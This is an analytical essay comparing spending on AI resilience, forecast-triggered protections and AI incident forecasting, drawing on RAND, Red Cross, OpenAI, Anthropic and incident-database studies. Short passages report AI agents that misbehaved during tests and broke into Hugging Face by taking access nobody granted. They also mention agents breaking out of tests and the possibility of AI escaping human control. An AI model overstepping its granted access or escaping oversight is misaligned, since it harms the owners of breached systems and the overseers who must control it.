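The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) gives a more practical reason for spending on resilience. Openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting access can at most give defenders some time. The paper proposes using that time to find and fix flaws at schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. It cites the early internet as a precedent. Teenagers could bring down major websites, and defenders responded with better browsers, faster patching and payments to people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers.

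Kapoor and Narayanan think governments have underinvested in this kind of work because it requires legislators, agencies and many other organisations to cooperate, while a president acting alone can restrict AI companies. Foundations may therefore find good projects that nobody else is funding. But if the obstacle is coordination, extra money will achieve less than a simple estimate of the benefits suggests.

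### Resilience as national policy

RAND published two papers in 2026 that apply the idea to whole countries. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (Ramzanali and Sitaraman, 2026) starts from the fact that leading experts disagree about how fast AI will progress and how dangerous it will be. It recommends that the central goal of AI policy be resilience, the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. It warns against waiting to see what happens, an approach that it says left society no better able to withstand the effects of social media.

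Jackson's paper, the second of the two, adds an economic argument. A country's gain from AI is the benefit minus the cost of accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that adopts AI late but limits the damage could overtake one that adopted it early. Jackson illustrates this with a latecomer whose costs are 5% lower than the leader's. Suppose AI brings each country $100 billion in benefits a year and costs the leader $95 billion in damage. The latecomer's damage is $90.25 billion, so it gains $9.75 billion a year while the leader gains $5 billion. If the latecomer starts five years late, its total gain will catch up with the leader's about ten years after the leader began.

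The effect is so large only because the costs are almost as large as the benefits. If the damage were $10 billion, a 5% reduction would raise the annual gain from $90 billion to $90.5 billion. The illustration also leaves out the cost of building the resilience, which a funder would need to know.

Jackson's worry about weak links is more useful for deciding who should pay. Companies may hesitate to protect themselves if an incident at a careless supplier or customer could reach them anyway. Each company also ignores some of the benefit its precautions bring to others, so the market will probably provide too little protection. The market can also provide too few forecasts, but a published forecast costs almost nothing to share, whereas every company has to install its own safeguards.

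Another reason to start before anyone can name the threat is the time that preparation takes. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments need years to build the capacity to govern very powerful AI, and so can't wait until it exists. This argument still relies on a loose forecast that there is a real possibility of such AI within ten years.

### Measuring fragility instead of predicting events

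Taleb argues that it is easier to tell whether something is fragile than to predict what will break it. One of his tests is whether harm accelerates as the stress increases. Suppose a computer outage costs a hospital $1 million if it lasts one day, $3 million if it lasts two days and $9 million if it lasts three. Shortening a three-day outage to two days saves $6 million, six times as much as preventing a one-day outage. The hospital should therefore work on recovering faster, whatever it thinks will cause the next outage.

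RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* describes an attempt to do something similar for essential services. Working with the AI Security Institute, RAND Europe is developing indicators of three things:

- how much an operator uses and depends on AI;
- what could make that dependence dangerous, such as reliance on one supplier, staff who have lost their skills, or failures that spread between connected systems;
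- how well developed the operator's safeguards and recovery plans are.

The researchers are studying energy and water in detail, with additional work on food and telecommunications. They are using interviews, surveys and scenario exercises, and checking the framework in workshops with operators and regulators.

Imagine two water companies that use the same AI software to control their pumps. One has staff who regularly practise running the pumps by hand, and the other no longer employs anyone who can. A regulator can see that the second company is in more danger without knowing the probability of a cyberattack, a software fault or a supplier's bankruptcy.

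The regulator is still predicting that the second company will cope worse if the software fails. But someone can test this prediction safely and soon by switching the software off during a quiet hour and timing how long the staff take to restore normal pressure. There is no comparable test for a forecast of a national catastrophe.

A planned drill is easier than a real attack, though, because an attacker can choose the worst moment and may disable the manual controls too. RAND Europe's framework is still in development, and it is not yet known whether operators with bad scores will suffer more in real disruptions. To find out, someone will have to record the scores in advance and compare them with what happens, as forecasters do with their predictions.

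### When the first failure is irreversible

Resilience requires people to survive a failure and learn from it. They can do that after an AI crashes a hospital's appointment system, but not after an AI-assisted pandemic that kills most of humanity. A recovery plan doesn't make such a disaster less likely, and if the probability is 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is about 37%.

Wildavsky had accepted a version of this objection ten years before *Searching for Safety*. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that when the slightest error could spread through a system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they couldn't recover from. Taleb goes further, arguing that people should avoid exposure to irreversible ruin even when they think it very improbable, because small risks accumulate and estimates of them are unreliable.

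Defenders of resilience can reply that preventing an irreversible disaster doesn't require forecasting a particular one. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials, which would work against a bioterrorist in any year, with or without AI. This seems right, but it means that a sensible budget for layers still involves anticipating some harms. The funder has to judge which harms would be irreversible, though not when they would happen.

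Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the first serious failure of an AI system would be fatal. They argue that organisations give a system important responsibilities only after it has done well with minor ones, so a dangerous system would fail while the stakes were still low. The incidents of July 2026 partly support this, because agents misbehaved during tests, did limited damage and gave people a chance to learn. However, the agents that broke into Hugging Face took access that nobody had given them, so a capable enough system may be able to do serious harm before anyone gives it important responsibilities. The argument also doesn't apply to someone who uses AI to cause a catastrophe on purpose.

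Some resilience measures, such as releasing open models, are irreversible too. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to be ready to change course on open models if AI develops differently than they expect. A government can stop future releases but can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Deciding what to protect first

A funder who follows the advice to "prepare for anything" still has to choose between backups, spare beds, software fixes and many other worthwhile things. In his letter, Wildavsky suggests guarding only against the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealing with the rest as they occur. But someone has to estimate probabilities to find the most likely ones.

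Wildavsky's other suggestion needs less foresight. He wanted the US to keep several sources of energy so that it could respond whatever happened to any one of them, and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it threatened to dominate. An AI funder could likewise start with single points of failure, such as an AI supplier that every hospital in a region depends on. This gives a rough order of priority, but it doesn't help the funder compare a vulnerable hospital system with a vulnerable water system.

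A funder can also favour measures that work against many threats, and simple arithmetic shows when this is the better choice. The value of a protection is the sum, over all threats, of

probability of the threat × damage it would do × share of that damage prevented.

Suppose five threats would each do the same amount of damage. For the same price, a funder can buy either a general protection that prevents 30% of the damage from all five or a specialised one that prevents 90% of the damage from one. The general protection is better unless that one threat accounts for more than a third of the combined probability. If the five are about equally likely, each accounts for about a fifth, so the funder can choose the general protection without knowing whether the annual probability of each is 1% or 10%.

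But if the best guess for that threat's share is 30% and the true share could easily be 40%, a forecast could change the decision and may be worth funding.

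## The case for letting forecasts trigger the layers

Even an accurate forecast prevents nothing until someone acts on it, and some protections are too expensive or disruptive to run all the time. People who hold the third view would solve both problems by having defenders agree in advance which forecasts will switch a layer on. They therefore think it is a mistake to fund only forecasts or only layers.

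### Hits and false alarms

*False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock and colleagues, argues that governments can improve short-term forecasts and plan for catastrophes at the same time. It responds to Taleb and two co-authors, who had called forecasting tournaments a "masquerade" because they reveal so little about the size of extreme losses. The paper compares Taleb's position to rejecting a way of improving people's eyesight by 30% because they still couldn't see a predator miles away. It adds that small events, such as minor naval clashes, may be early warnings of large ones. An AI equivalent might be a rise in the number of agents that break out of tests.

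They describe the relationship between the two programmes with signal detection theory, a standard way to measure how well someone distinguishes real signals from noise. A forecaster's hit rate is the share of real events that they warned of, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-events that drew a warning. Anyone can get a hit rate of 100% by raising the alarm every time, so the test of skill is how few false alarms a forecaster needs to reach a given hit rate. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical figures, loosely based on tournament results:

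| Hit rate | False-alarm rate, superforecasters | False-alarm rate, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

Better forecasting lowers the false-alarm rate within each row. The decision-maker chooses the row based on how much worse a missed attack would be than a false alarm. Someone as worried about catastrophe as Taleb would choose the bottom row. Superforecasters would still help them, but only slightly, because both groups raise so many false alarms at that level.

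Tetlock and colleagues admit that nobody knows how rare an event has to be before their methods stop helping. They think Taleb should admit that people can't decide which alarms to ignore without judging probabilities, even if they never state them. Without such judgments, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto a technology, such as genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. Taleb limits his precautions to fat-tailed risks that could spread through a whole system, but someone still has to judge whether a particular story about such a risk is plausible.

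In *The Probability Conflation* (2023), Taleb, Richman and colleagues rejected the compromise and asked for proof that better probabilities help anyone make decisions. They asked whether refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make a difference in any practical situation. They also said that, in their experience of risk and insurance, decision-makers are usually poor at handling probabilities. That is a good reason not to hand a president a percentage during a crisis, but it is also a reason to agree on the response beforehand.

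### When a forecast is worth acting on

Meteorologists have an old answer to the question about 15% and 17%, which *Predictability and economic value* traces back to Ångström in 1922. Suppose someone can pay a cost *C* to protect against an event that would otherwise cause a loss *L*, and the probability of the event is *p*. Protecting costs *C*, while not protecting costs *p* × *L* on average. They should therefore protect when

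*p* > *C*/*L*.

Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* (2014) gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth as much as the loss, which is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above 10%. By the same rule, moving a forecast from 15% to 17% changes the decision only for someone whose precaution costs between 15% and 17% of the loss, so Taleb and colleagues are right that this refinement would rarely matter. But moving it from 1% to 10%, as in Tetlock and colleagues' pandemic example, would change the decision for anyone whose precaution costs between 1% and 10% of the loss.

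The rule also requires a reasonable estimate of the loss, so Taleb's worry about fat tails applies here too. If the average loss is seven times what the funder thinks, the right threshold is a seventh as high.

For an AI example, suppose an attack on a country's power grid would cause $10 billion in damage and full protection costs $100 million a year. The funder should then protect the grid in any year when the chance of an attack is above 1%. If the base rate is 2% a year, leaving the grid unprotected costs an average of $200 million a year, and permanent protection costs $100 million.

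The funder could instead switch the protection on only when a forecaster raises the alarm. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives a formula for the average cost of doing this, where *s* is the base rate, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate:

*sHC* + (1 − *s*)*FC* + *s*(1 − *H*)*L*.

For a superforecaster with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, the three terms are:

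- protection in years with an attack: 0.02 × 0.84 × $100 million = $1.7 million
- protection in years with a false alarm: 0.98 × 0.50 × $100 million = $49 million
- damage from attacks without a warning: 0.02 × 0.16 × $10 billion = $32 million

The total is about $83 million a year, $17 million less than permanent protection, so the funder should pay at most $17 million a year for the forecasts. With an ordinary forecaster, whose false-alarm rate is 67%, the total is about $99 million, which saves only about $1 million a year.

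The result depends heavily on the base rate. With the same hit rate of 84%, the average yearly costs are:

| Chance of an attack each year | Never protect | Always protect | Act on a superforecaster's warnings | Act on an ordinary forecaster's warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10m | $100m | $52m | $69m |
| 1% | $100m | $100m | $66m | $83m |
| 2% | $200m | $100m | $83m | $99m |
| 5% | $500m | $100m | $132m | $148m |

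CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, points out that warnings are most valuable when the base rate equals the ratio of cost to loss, which here is 1% a year. With these hit and false-alarm rates, acting on the superforecaster's warnings is the cheapest choice only if the base rate is between about 0.6% and 3%. Below that range the funder should do nothing, and above it they should leave the protection on.

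When the base rate is 2%, a superforecaster's warning raises the chance of an attack that year to 3.3%, and the lack of a warning lowers it to 0.65%. The funder would have protected the grid without a forecast, so all the savings come from years when the risk is low enough to switch the protection off. When an ordinary forecaster gives no warning, the chance is still 0.98%, barely below the 1% threshold for switching it off.

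When the base rate is 0.1%, even a superforecaster's warning raises the chance of an attack to only 0.17%, so the funder should ignore it. Asking for fewer alarms doesn't help much. At a hit rate of 50%, the average cost is $21 million, still twice the cost of doing nothing. If the hypothetical superforecaster's skill stays the same at stricter thresholds, the best policy is to raise the alarm about once in 400 years, which would catch 3.5% of attacks and save about $100,000 a year.

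Stephenson shows that the problem gets worse as events become extremely rare. Acting on warnings can then be better than doing nothing only if the warnings are much rarer than the events. This is a serious difficulty for using forecasts of specific AI catastrophes as triggers.

But the lowest average cost may be the wrong goal for someone who couldn't survive the loss. At a base rate of 0.1%, never protecting costs an average of $10 million a year, but the country pays it as a $10 billion loss about once in a thousand years. In Stephenson's example of freezing days, where protection costs a tenth of the damage, a false-alarm rate of 8% gives the lowest average loss, but a rate of 23% is best for limiting losses in an unusually bad month. So someone who couldn't survive a large loss can rationally want more alarms than the simple rule allows, and they still benefit from a better forecaster.

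### What the example assumes

The power-grid example assumes that protection always works. If it prevented only half the damage, never protecting and always protecting would each cost $200 million a year at a base rate of 2%, while acting on the superforecaster's warnings would cost $167 million. Weaker protection can therefore make a trigger more useful, because paying for it all the time is harder to justify.

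The example also assumes that defenders can switch the protection on in time, and this assumption matters much more. If just over one in ten of the superforecaster's correct warnings came too late, the $17 million advantage over permanent protection would disappear.

The example also assumes that skill at forecasting common events carries over to rare ones. Its hypothetical figures reflect tournaments on events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening, but it applies them to events with a 2% chance. If superforecasters did no better than ordinary forecasters on such events, the saving would fall from $17 million to less than $1 million.

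Finally, people have to obey the warnings. At a base rate of 2%, the superforecaster would raise about 25 alarms for every real attack. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* extends the cost-loss model to include the chance that people ignore a warning. If the grid's operators ignored one warning in five, the average cost would rise to $106 million, more than the cost of permanent protection.

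### How the Red Cross uses triggers

The 2011 famine in southern Somalia came after 11 months of early warning. According to *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015), during several months of urgent warnings donors provided only 47% of the money that aid agencies had requested. Within two months of the famine declaration, funding exceeded the original request, but by then the situation was so bad that the agencies had nearly doubled their request.

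Coughlan de Perez and colleagues attribute such delays partly to donors' discomfort with paying for something likely but uncertain, and partly to unclear responsibility. Officials also fear blame for acting "in vain". In forecast-based financing, an organisation deals with these problems before the forecast arrives. It matches each level of forecast to an action, sets money aside, and names the person who has to act. Everyone accepts that some of the money will go on false alarms.

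The authors extend the cost-loss rule to include the extra cost of a false alarm, such as taking supplies back to a warehouse. If *R* is the share of warnings that a disaster follows and *D* is this extra cost, the action is worthwhile when

*R* × *L* > *C* + (1 − *R*) × *D*.

In one study of rainfall alerts in England and Wales, flooding followed nine of 36 advisories, so *R* was 25%. Suppose that clearing some drains costs £10,000 and that a false alarm costs another £2,000. Clearing them after every advisory is worthwhile if it prevents more than £46,000 of damage per flood.

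Emergency workers were more cautious than this rule, saying they could do little beyond raising awareness if fewer than 70% of warnings were correct. Of those who received the alerts, 86% called them useful but only 59% reported acting on them. In the power-grid example, about 3% of the warnings would be correct, so a funder can't assume that grid operators will act on them just because the arithmetic supports doing so.

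The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) now runs a large-scale scheme that releases money to a national society when a forecast or a measurement, such as the height of a river, crosses an agreed threshold. For example, the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre reports that the Bangladesh Red Crescent first activated its heatwave plan in 2024. The IFRC's emergency fund sent just under 500,000 Swiss francs to help 124,000 vulnerable people in Dhaka, or about four francs each.

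The IFRC reports that the fund spent 12.7 million francs on action before disasters and 64.9 million on responding to them in 2025. It wants to raise the share for early action from 16% to at least 25% by 2030. However, its 2026 plan still includes deciding how to define and measure the fund's impact, so this growth is better evidence that triggers are practical than that they reduce harm.

Triggers don't remove the need for permanent spending either, since a forecast is useful only if volunteers are trained to act on it. IFRC's *Anticipatory Pillar of the DREF* explains that each full plan includes work every year to keep the national society ready to respond.

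It is also much easier to choose thresholds for floods than for AI incidents, because floods happen often enough for people to use past data. This is getting harder even for weather, although the climate is changing much more slowly than AI. The Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre's *Red Cross Red Crescent announces major report on making early action* warns that a warming climate is gradually making the past a worse guide to the future.

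Some AI incidents may give no warning separate from the incident itself. IFRC's *Pilot phase Review* (2025) found that the line between anticipation and response is often blurry for hazards other than weather. The same is probably true of cyberattacks, where the first sign of danger may be an intruder already inside the network.

### Capability thresholds at AI companies

AI companies mostly base their triggers on what a model can do. They plan to use stronger safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

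OpenAI's trigger went off in August 2026, when the company was testing an unreleased model, Astra, and concluded that it couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking ability. A model has this ability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause on any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

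OpenAI acted before it was sure, as the cost-loss rule recommends when a delay would do little harm compared with a possible catastrophe. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold. In tests where people or programs tried to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that Astra was released on 3 September.

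OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI also warned users that its checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems. The extra computing and the interrupted work are the false-alarm costs in the formula.

The trigger seems to have worked here, although OpenAI itself decided both when the model had crossed the threshold and when the safeguards were good enough. But the threshold gave no warning of the Hugging Face break-in in July, when OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. The company paused some training for two weeks after the break-in and then added many of the missing controls, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". It is now rewriting the framework, most of which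 dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In a review of its first two and a half years with such a policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

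Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards in May 2025 while still uncertain whether they were needed, and says the policy pushed it to develop better filters. It could act on uncertain evidence itself, but that evidence was too weak to persuade other companies or governments to act.

A trigger at one company may do little if its competitors carry on. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. GovAI judged it better for Anthropic to be honest about these limits than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow in practice. That is reasonable, but a funder should consider a trigger much weaker if a company can revise it when it becomes expensive than if it is backed by money and a legal duty.

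Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) defines "alert thresholds" to flag when a model might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. These thresholds are meant to provide a "safety buffer", and Google may test more often if progress speeds up. However, the company may wait until a model reaches the critical level to choose specific safeguards, whereas the Red Cross settles the action, the budget and the person responsible before the river rises. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, also criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

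Thresholds can also trigger action after a model's release. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes how a company could prepare to respond to signs such as unusual patterns of use by blocking users, limiting how often they can query the model, or shutting the model down. But these options mostly disappear once people can download the model and run it themselves.

### Adaptation buffers

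Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, suggests a way to use capability thresholds even though dangerous abilities will eventually spread. Training the best model gets more expensive each year, but reproducing any particular ability gets much cheaper. An ability that at first requires a world-class computing cluster may run on a laptop a couple of years later. Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer", during which society knows what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare.

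For example, when a leading company finds that its newest model can break into hospital networks, hospitals could start replacing vulnerable software before criminals can download an equally capable model. The trigger is a measurement of the model, so nobody has to predict which hospital criminals will attack or when. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argued for adaptation alongside restrictions on what AI systems can do.

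Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can delay the spread of a dangerous ability, and researchers can get better at forecasting when it will first appear. A year's warning before the first model has the ability is as useful to a hospital as a year's delay afterwards. This is a good case for funding capability forecasts, but forecasters tend to underestimate AI progress, so defenders should expect some warnings to come late.

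Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. Someone could also invent a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, since people have little experience with machines more capable than themselves. The buffer is therefore most useful against misuse that defenders understand and can counter within months.

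### Layers that can't wait

A layer can wait for a trigger only if people can put it in place within the warning time. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues point out that nobody can build a drainage canal after a short-term flood forecast, although a seasonal forecast may leave time to clear an existing one. Many AI defences have a similar slow part and fast part:

| What a trigger can start | What has to exist already |
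|---|---|
| Pausing a training run when an agent behaves dangerously | Monitoring that can detect the behaviour |
| Calling in extra security staff | Trained staff and secure, well-tested systems |
| Handing out protective equipment | A stockpile |
| Making a vaccine against a new pathogen | Disease monitoring, vaccine research and factories |

Toner's own list of defences includes several that are slow to build, such as disease monitoring, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and the capacity to produce vaccines quickly. She also wants a large programme to help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security. These projects could easily take longer than the few months it takes a downloadable model to match the best closed ones.

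Protecting model weights from the most capable governments may take even longer. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, the highest of the report's five security levels is "currently not possible", and companies will probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. A company will probably be too late if it starts this work only once it has a model that foreign spies would want to steal.

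As with DNA screening, a funder of slow layers mainly needs a rough forecast of the rate of incidents. Suppose a vaccine factory costs $500 million to build and run, lasts for 20 years, and would prevent $10 billion of damage in a pandemic. Ignoring interest, it is worth building if the chance of a pandemic is above 0.25% a year. If the true chance is 2%, each year of delay costs $200 million on average. A funder who thinks the chance is between 1% and 5% should therefore start building now.

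## How well AI incidents have been forecast so far

A forecast that is wrong by a factor of five can be accurate enough for a funder deciding whether to build a vaccine factory, but switching protection on and off requires a much better one. Forecasts of how many AI incidents people will report in a year are the easiest to check. There is much less evidence of how accurate forecasts of particular incidents have been.

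### Forecasting the number of incidents

In November 2025, a team from a forecasting hackathon fitted a statistical model to the AI Incident Database and used it to forecast the number of incidents each year until 2030. They used Poisson regression, a common method for counts of separate events. If the expected number of incidents in a year is *λ*, the probability of exactly *k* incidents is

*λ*ᵏ × exp(−*λ*) / *k*!

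The expected number changes over time. In simplified form, the team assumed that

log *λ* = *a* + *b* × (year) + *c* × (years since 2021),

where the last term is zero before 2021. Because this is an equation for the logarithm, each extra year multiplies the expected count by the same factor. The last term lets that factor rise after 2021, when the records began to grow faster. The median forecasts were 302 incidents for 2025, 438 for 2026 and 1,902 for 2030, or growth of about 45% a year.

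To test the model, the team forecast 2022, 2023 and 2024 using only data from earlier years. They compared the results with a naive rule, which takes the average of the last three years and scales it up by the recent growth rate.

| Year | Incidents in the team's data | Model's forecast | Model's error | Naive rule's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7 | about 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 21 |
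| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 11 | 55 |
| Average | | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

The naive rule was closer in two of the three years, so the model's lead comes entirely from 2024. The rule is also easy to beat, since a three-year average lags behind anything that grows quickly. A stronger baseline would apply the previous year's percentage growth to the count. It would have forecast 227 for 2024, which is about as close to the actual count as the model's forecast.

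The test was not completely blind either. The team put the bend at 2021 after seeing what happened next, and adjusted the width of their uncertainty ranges until all three years fell inside them. The width of these one-year ranges averaged about 1.7 times the count, while the 2030 range, from 1,250 to 2,500, has a width of only about two thirds of its median. A forecast five years ahead should be less certain than one for next year, so the 2030 range is probably much too narrow.

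### Scoring the forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the database's total for 2025 as 362, so the forecast of 302 was 17% too low. Most of the year was over when the team published the forecast. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the count for January to October had already passed the total for 2024. Repeating the previous year's growth rate would have given 310, slightly closer than the model's forecast.

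The size of the forecast's error depends on which total you use. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* (2026) gives an earlier count of 346 for 2025. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) explains that the database's editors keep updating past years. For 2024, Stanford HAI has 233 incidents and the team had 215. The difference may be because the team used only incidents that it could match to a separate set of labels. If the same share of incidents were left out for 2025, the forecast should be compared with 334 incidents, and it would be 10% too low.

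An error of 10% to 17% is respectable for a count that grew by more than half in a year, but it is larger than a Poisson model would predict. If incidents were independent and the expected total was 302, the standard deviation would be √302, or about 17, and a total of 362 would be extremely unlikely. Incidents are not independent, because scammers copy one another and editors add records in batches. The team allowed for some of this by using a wider distribution in its simulations.

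The forecasts by type of incident seem to have been much less accurate. The median forecast for "malicious actors and misuse" in 2025 was 76, down from 83 in 2024. Yet Voice&Data reports that researchers at Cybernews found 132 cases of fraud alone among the 346 incidents, and the classification the team used puts fraud under malicious misuse. The two groups sorted the incidents separately, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but the forecast decline probably didn't happen. A funder choosing between defences against fraud and defences against faulty software needs the breakdown by type more than the total.

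It is too early to score the forecast of 438 incidents for 2026. The AI Incident Database had reached incident 1361 by the end of January, according to its editor's *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), and the database's *Large language model developers* now lists incident 1836. Many of those 475 new records are of older events. Of the first 122 incidents in Atherton's list for May to July, only 72 are dated 2026. If that share is typical, the database holds roughly 300 incidents from 2026 so far. Editors will add more for months after the year ends, so 438 is still plausible.

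The team's most striking claim was that the annual count would be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030. They got this by dividing the ends of the 2030 range by 215, which they described as the count for 2025. Their own table gives 215 as the count for 2024. The choice of starting point makes a large difference:

| Starting count | Increase if 2030 has 1,250 incidents | Increase if 2030 has 2,500 incidents |
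|---|---|---|
| 215 (the team's count for 2024) | 5.8 times | 11.6 times |
| 302 (the team's forecast for 2025) | 4.1 times | 8.3 times |
| 362 (Stanford HAI's count for 2025) | 3.5 times | 6.9 times |

So the claim should have been about a 4- to 8-fold increase from the 2025 forecast, or a 3.5- to 7-fold increase from the number editors recorded. The mistake affects the multiple, not the 2030 forecast. If the count grew from 362 at the rate the model implies, it would reach about 2,280 in 2030, which is still within the team's range.

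### Why a count of reports is not a rate of harm

Even a perfect forecast of the database's total could mislead a funder. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that a count of reports mixes three things together:

reported incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share that people report.

Suppose people use a chatbot three times as much as last year, and each use is half as likely to cause harm. The number of incidents will rise by 50%, even though the chatbot has become safer. If journalists also become twice as likely to report each incident, the number of reported incidents will triple.

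Chatbots and self-harm may resemble the first part of this example. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that total harm is increasing but use is growing significantly faster, so chatbots are becoming safer per use. The cause of the increase affects what a funder should fund. Limits on who can use a product may help most if the main cause is growing use, whereas the product itself needs fixing if each use is becoming more dangerous.

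Abraham and colleagues compared the database's monthly count of self-driving car incidents from January 2019 to February 2025 with a much better record, the reports that companies file with California. The state requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year. The correlation was 0.123, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Allowing for publication delays of up to six months raised it to at most 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

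They also used each record to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two records agreed on the phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, while California had at least one collision in every month. Some of the mismatch may come from coverage, since the database includes crashes outside California. But self-driving cars are large, visible and closely regulated, so press reports are probably no better a guide to incidents on private computers than to self-driving crashes.

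The database doesn't include mileage, so its incident counts alone can't show whether the cars were getting safer. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed about the same while the cars' mileage rose. Incidents per million miles seemed to fall, although the trend was weak enough to be due to chance.

Abraham and colleagues think experts can make up for some of these gaps. They read the individual reports on self-driving cars, without the California data, and worked out roughly when companies had expanded or left the market. This is a sensible use of the database, but the researchers already knew the industry's recent history, so it doesn't show that a panel could do the same for a technology it knows less well. For deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people), they adjusted the count for media attention and the software's popularity. The adjusted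 series jumped in March 2022, while the raw count didn't surge until 2023. That would be a valuable early warning if the adjustment is right, but the researchers had to estimate use from the number of people who had bookmarked the software online.

Editors' choices also affect the count. Atherton noticed reports of faked videos around an election in Kosovo, then searched back through local news for earlier ones. About 15 of the 148 records added between May and July came from this search or the election itself. Atherton had run similar searches of Balkan news sources between February and April. These searches improve the archive but make the trend harder to interpret, and anyone forecasting the annual total has to guess what one editor will research next.

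Other counts are far higher. The OECD's automated monitor found an average of 326 incidents a month in early 2026, according to Stanford HAI, nearly as many as the AI Incident Database records in a year. In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus relays an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents at OpenAI and other companies, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. Companies have a reason to keep such records private, because the data they need to make their products safer is also evidence for people who want to sue them (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*).

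Finally, a count gives every incident the same weight. The Hugging Face break-in counts as much as a scam in which someone used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to get a Florida couple to pay a fake vet's bill. Weighting incidents by severity would help, but people disagree about severity. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers rated the harm in ten incidents, and their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten incidents is a very small sample, but people will have similar disagreements over whether a forecast of the number of "severe" incidents was right unless its rules define severity in deaths, dollars or something else that people can count.

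Better statistical methods won't solve most of these problems. A funder who wants useful rate forecasts should probably pay first for data on how much people use each kind of AI system, and for incident reporting that doesn't depend on journalists.

### A question about a state-backed attack

Forecasts of single events avoid some of these problems because the question can include a definition of the event. In December 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative posed the question *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), which covered attacks on critical infrastructure in any G20 country before 1 July 2026. The programme, which has since closed, collected 327 forecasts from 67 people. Their final combined forecast was a 4% chance, and the question resolved as no.

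The forecasters' final Brier score of 0.0016 looks excellent, but a forecast of 20% would also have scored well, at 0.04. As with the two experts in the earlier example, the result favours the lower forecast by only about 1.2 to one. It would take 17 independent questions like this, all resolving as no, to favour it by more than 20 to one.

The rules were fairly loose about damage and AI involvement. A two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million was enough damage. AI-written phishing emails counted as AI involvement, and credible reports calling the attack "AI-assisted" were sufficient evidence. The rules on attribution and timing were much stricter. A government, a major security company or a similar body had to link the attackers to a state, and every condition had to be met by the deadline. If a state had shut down a port in May but investigators had not identified the state until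 August, the answer would still have been no.

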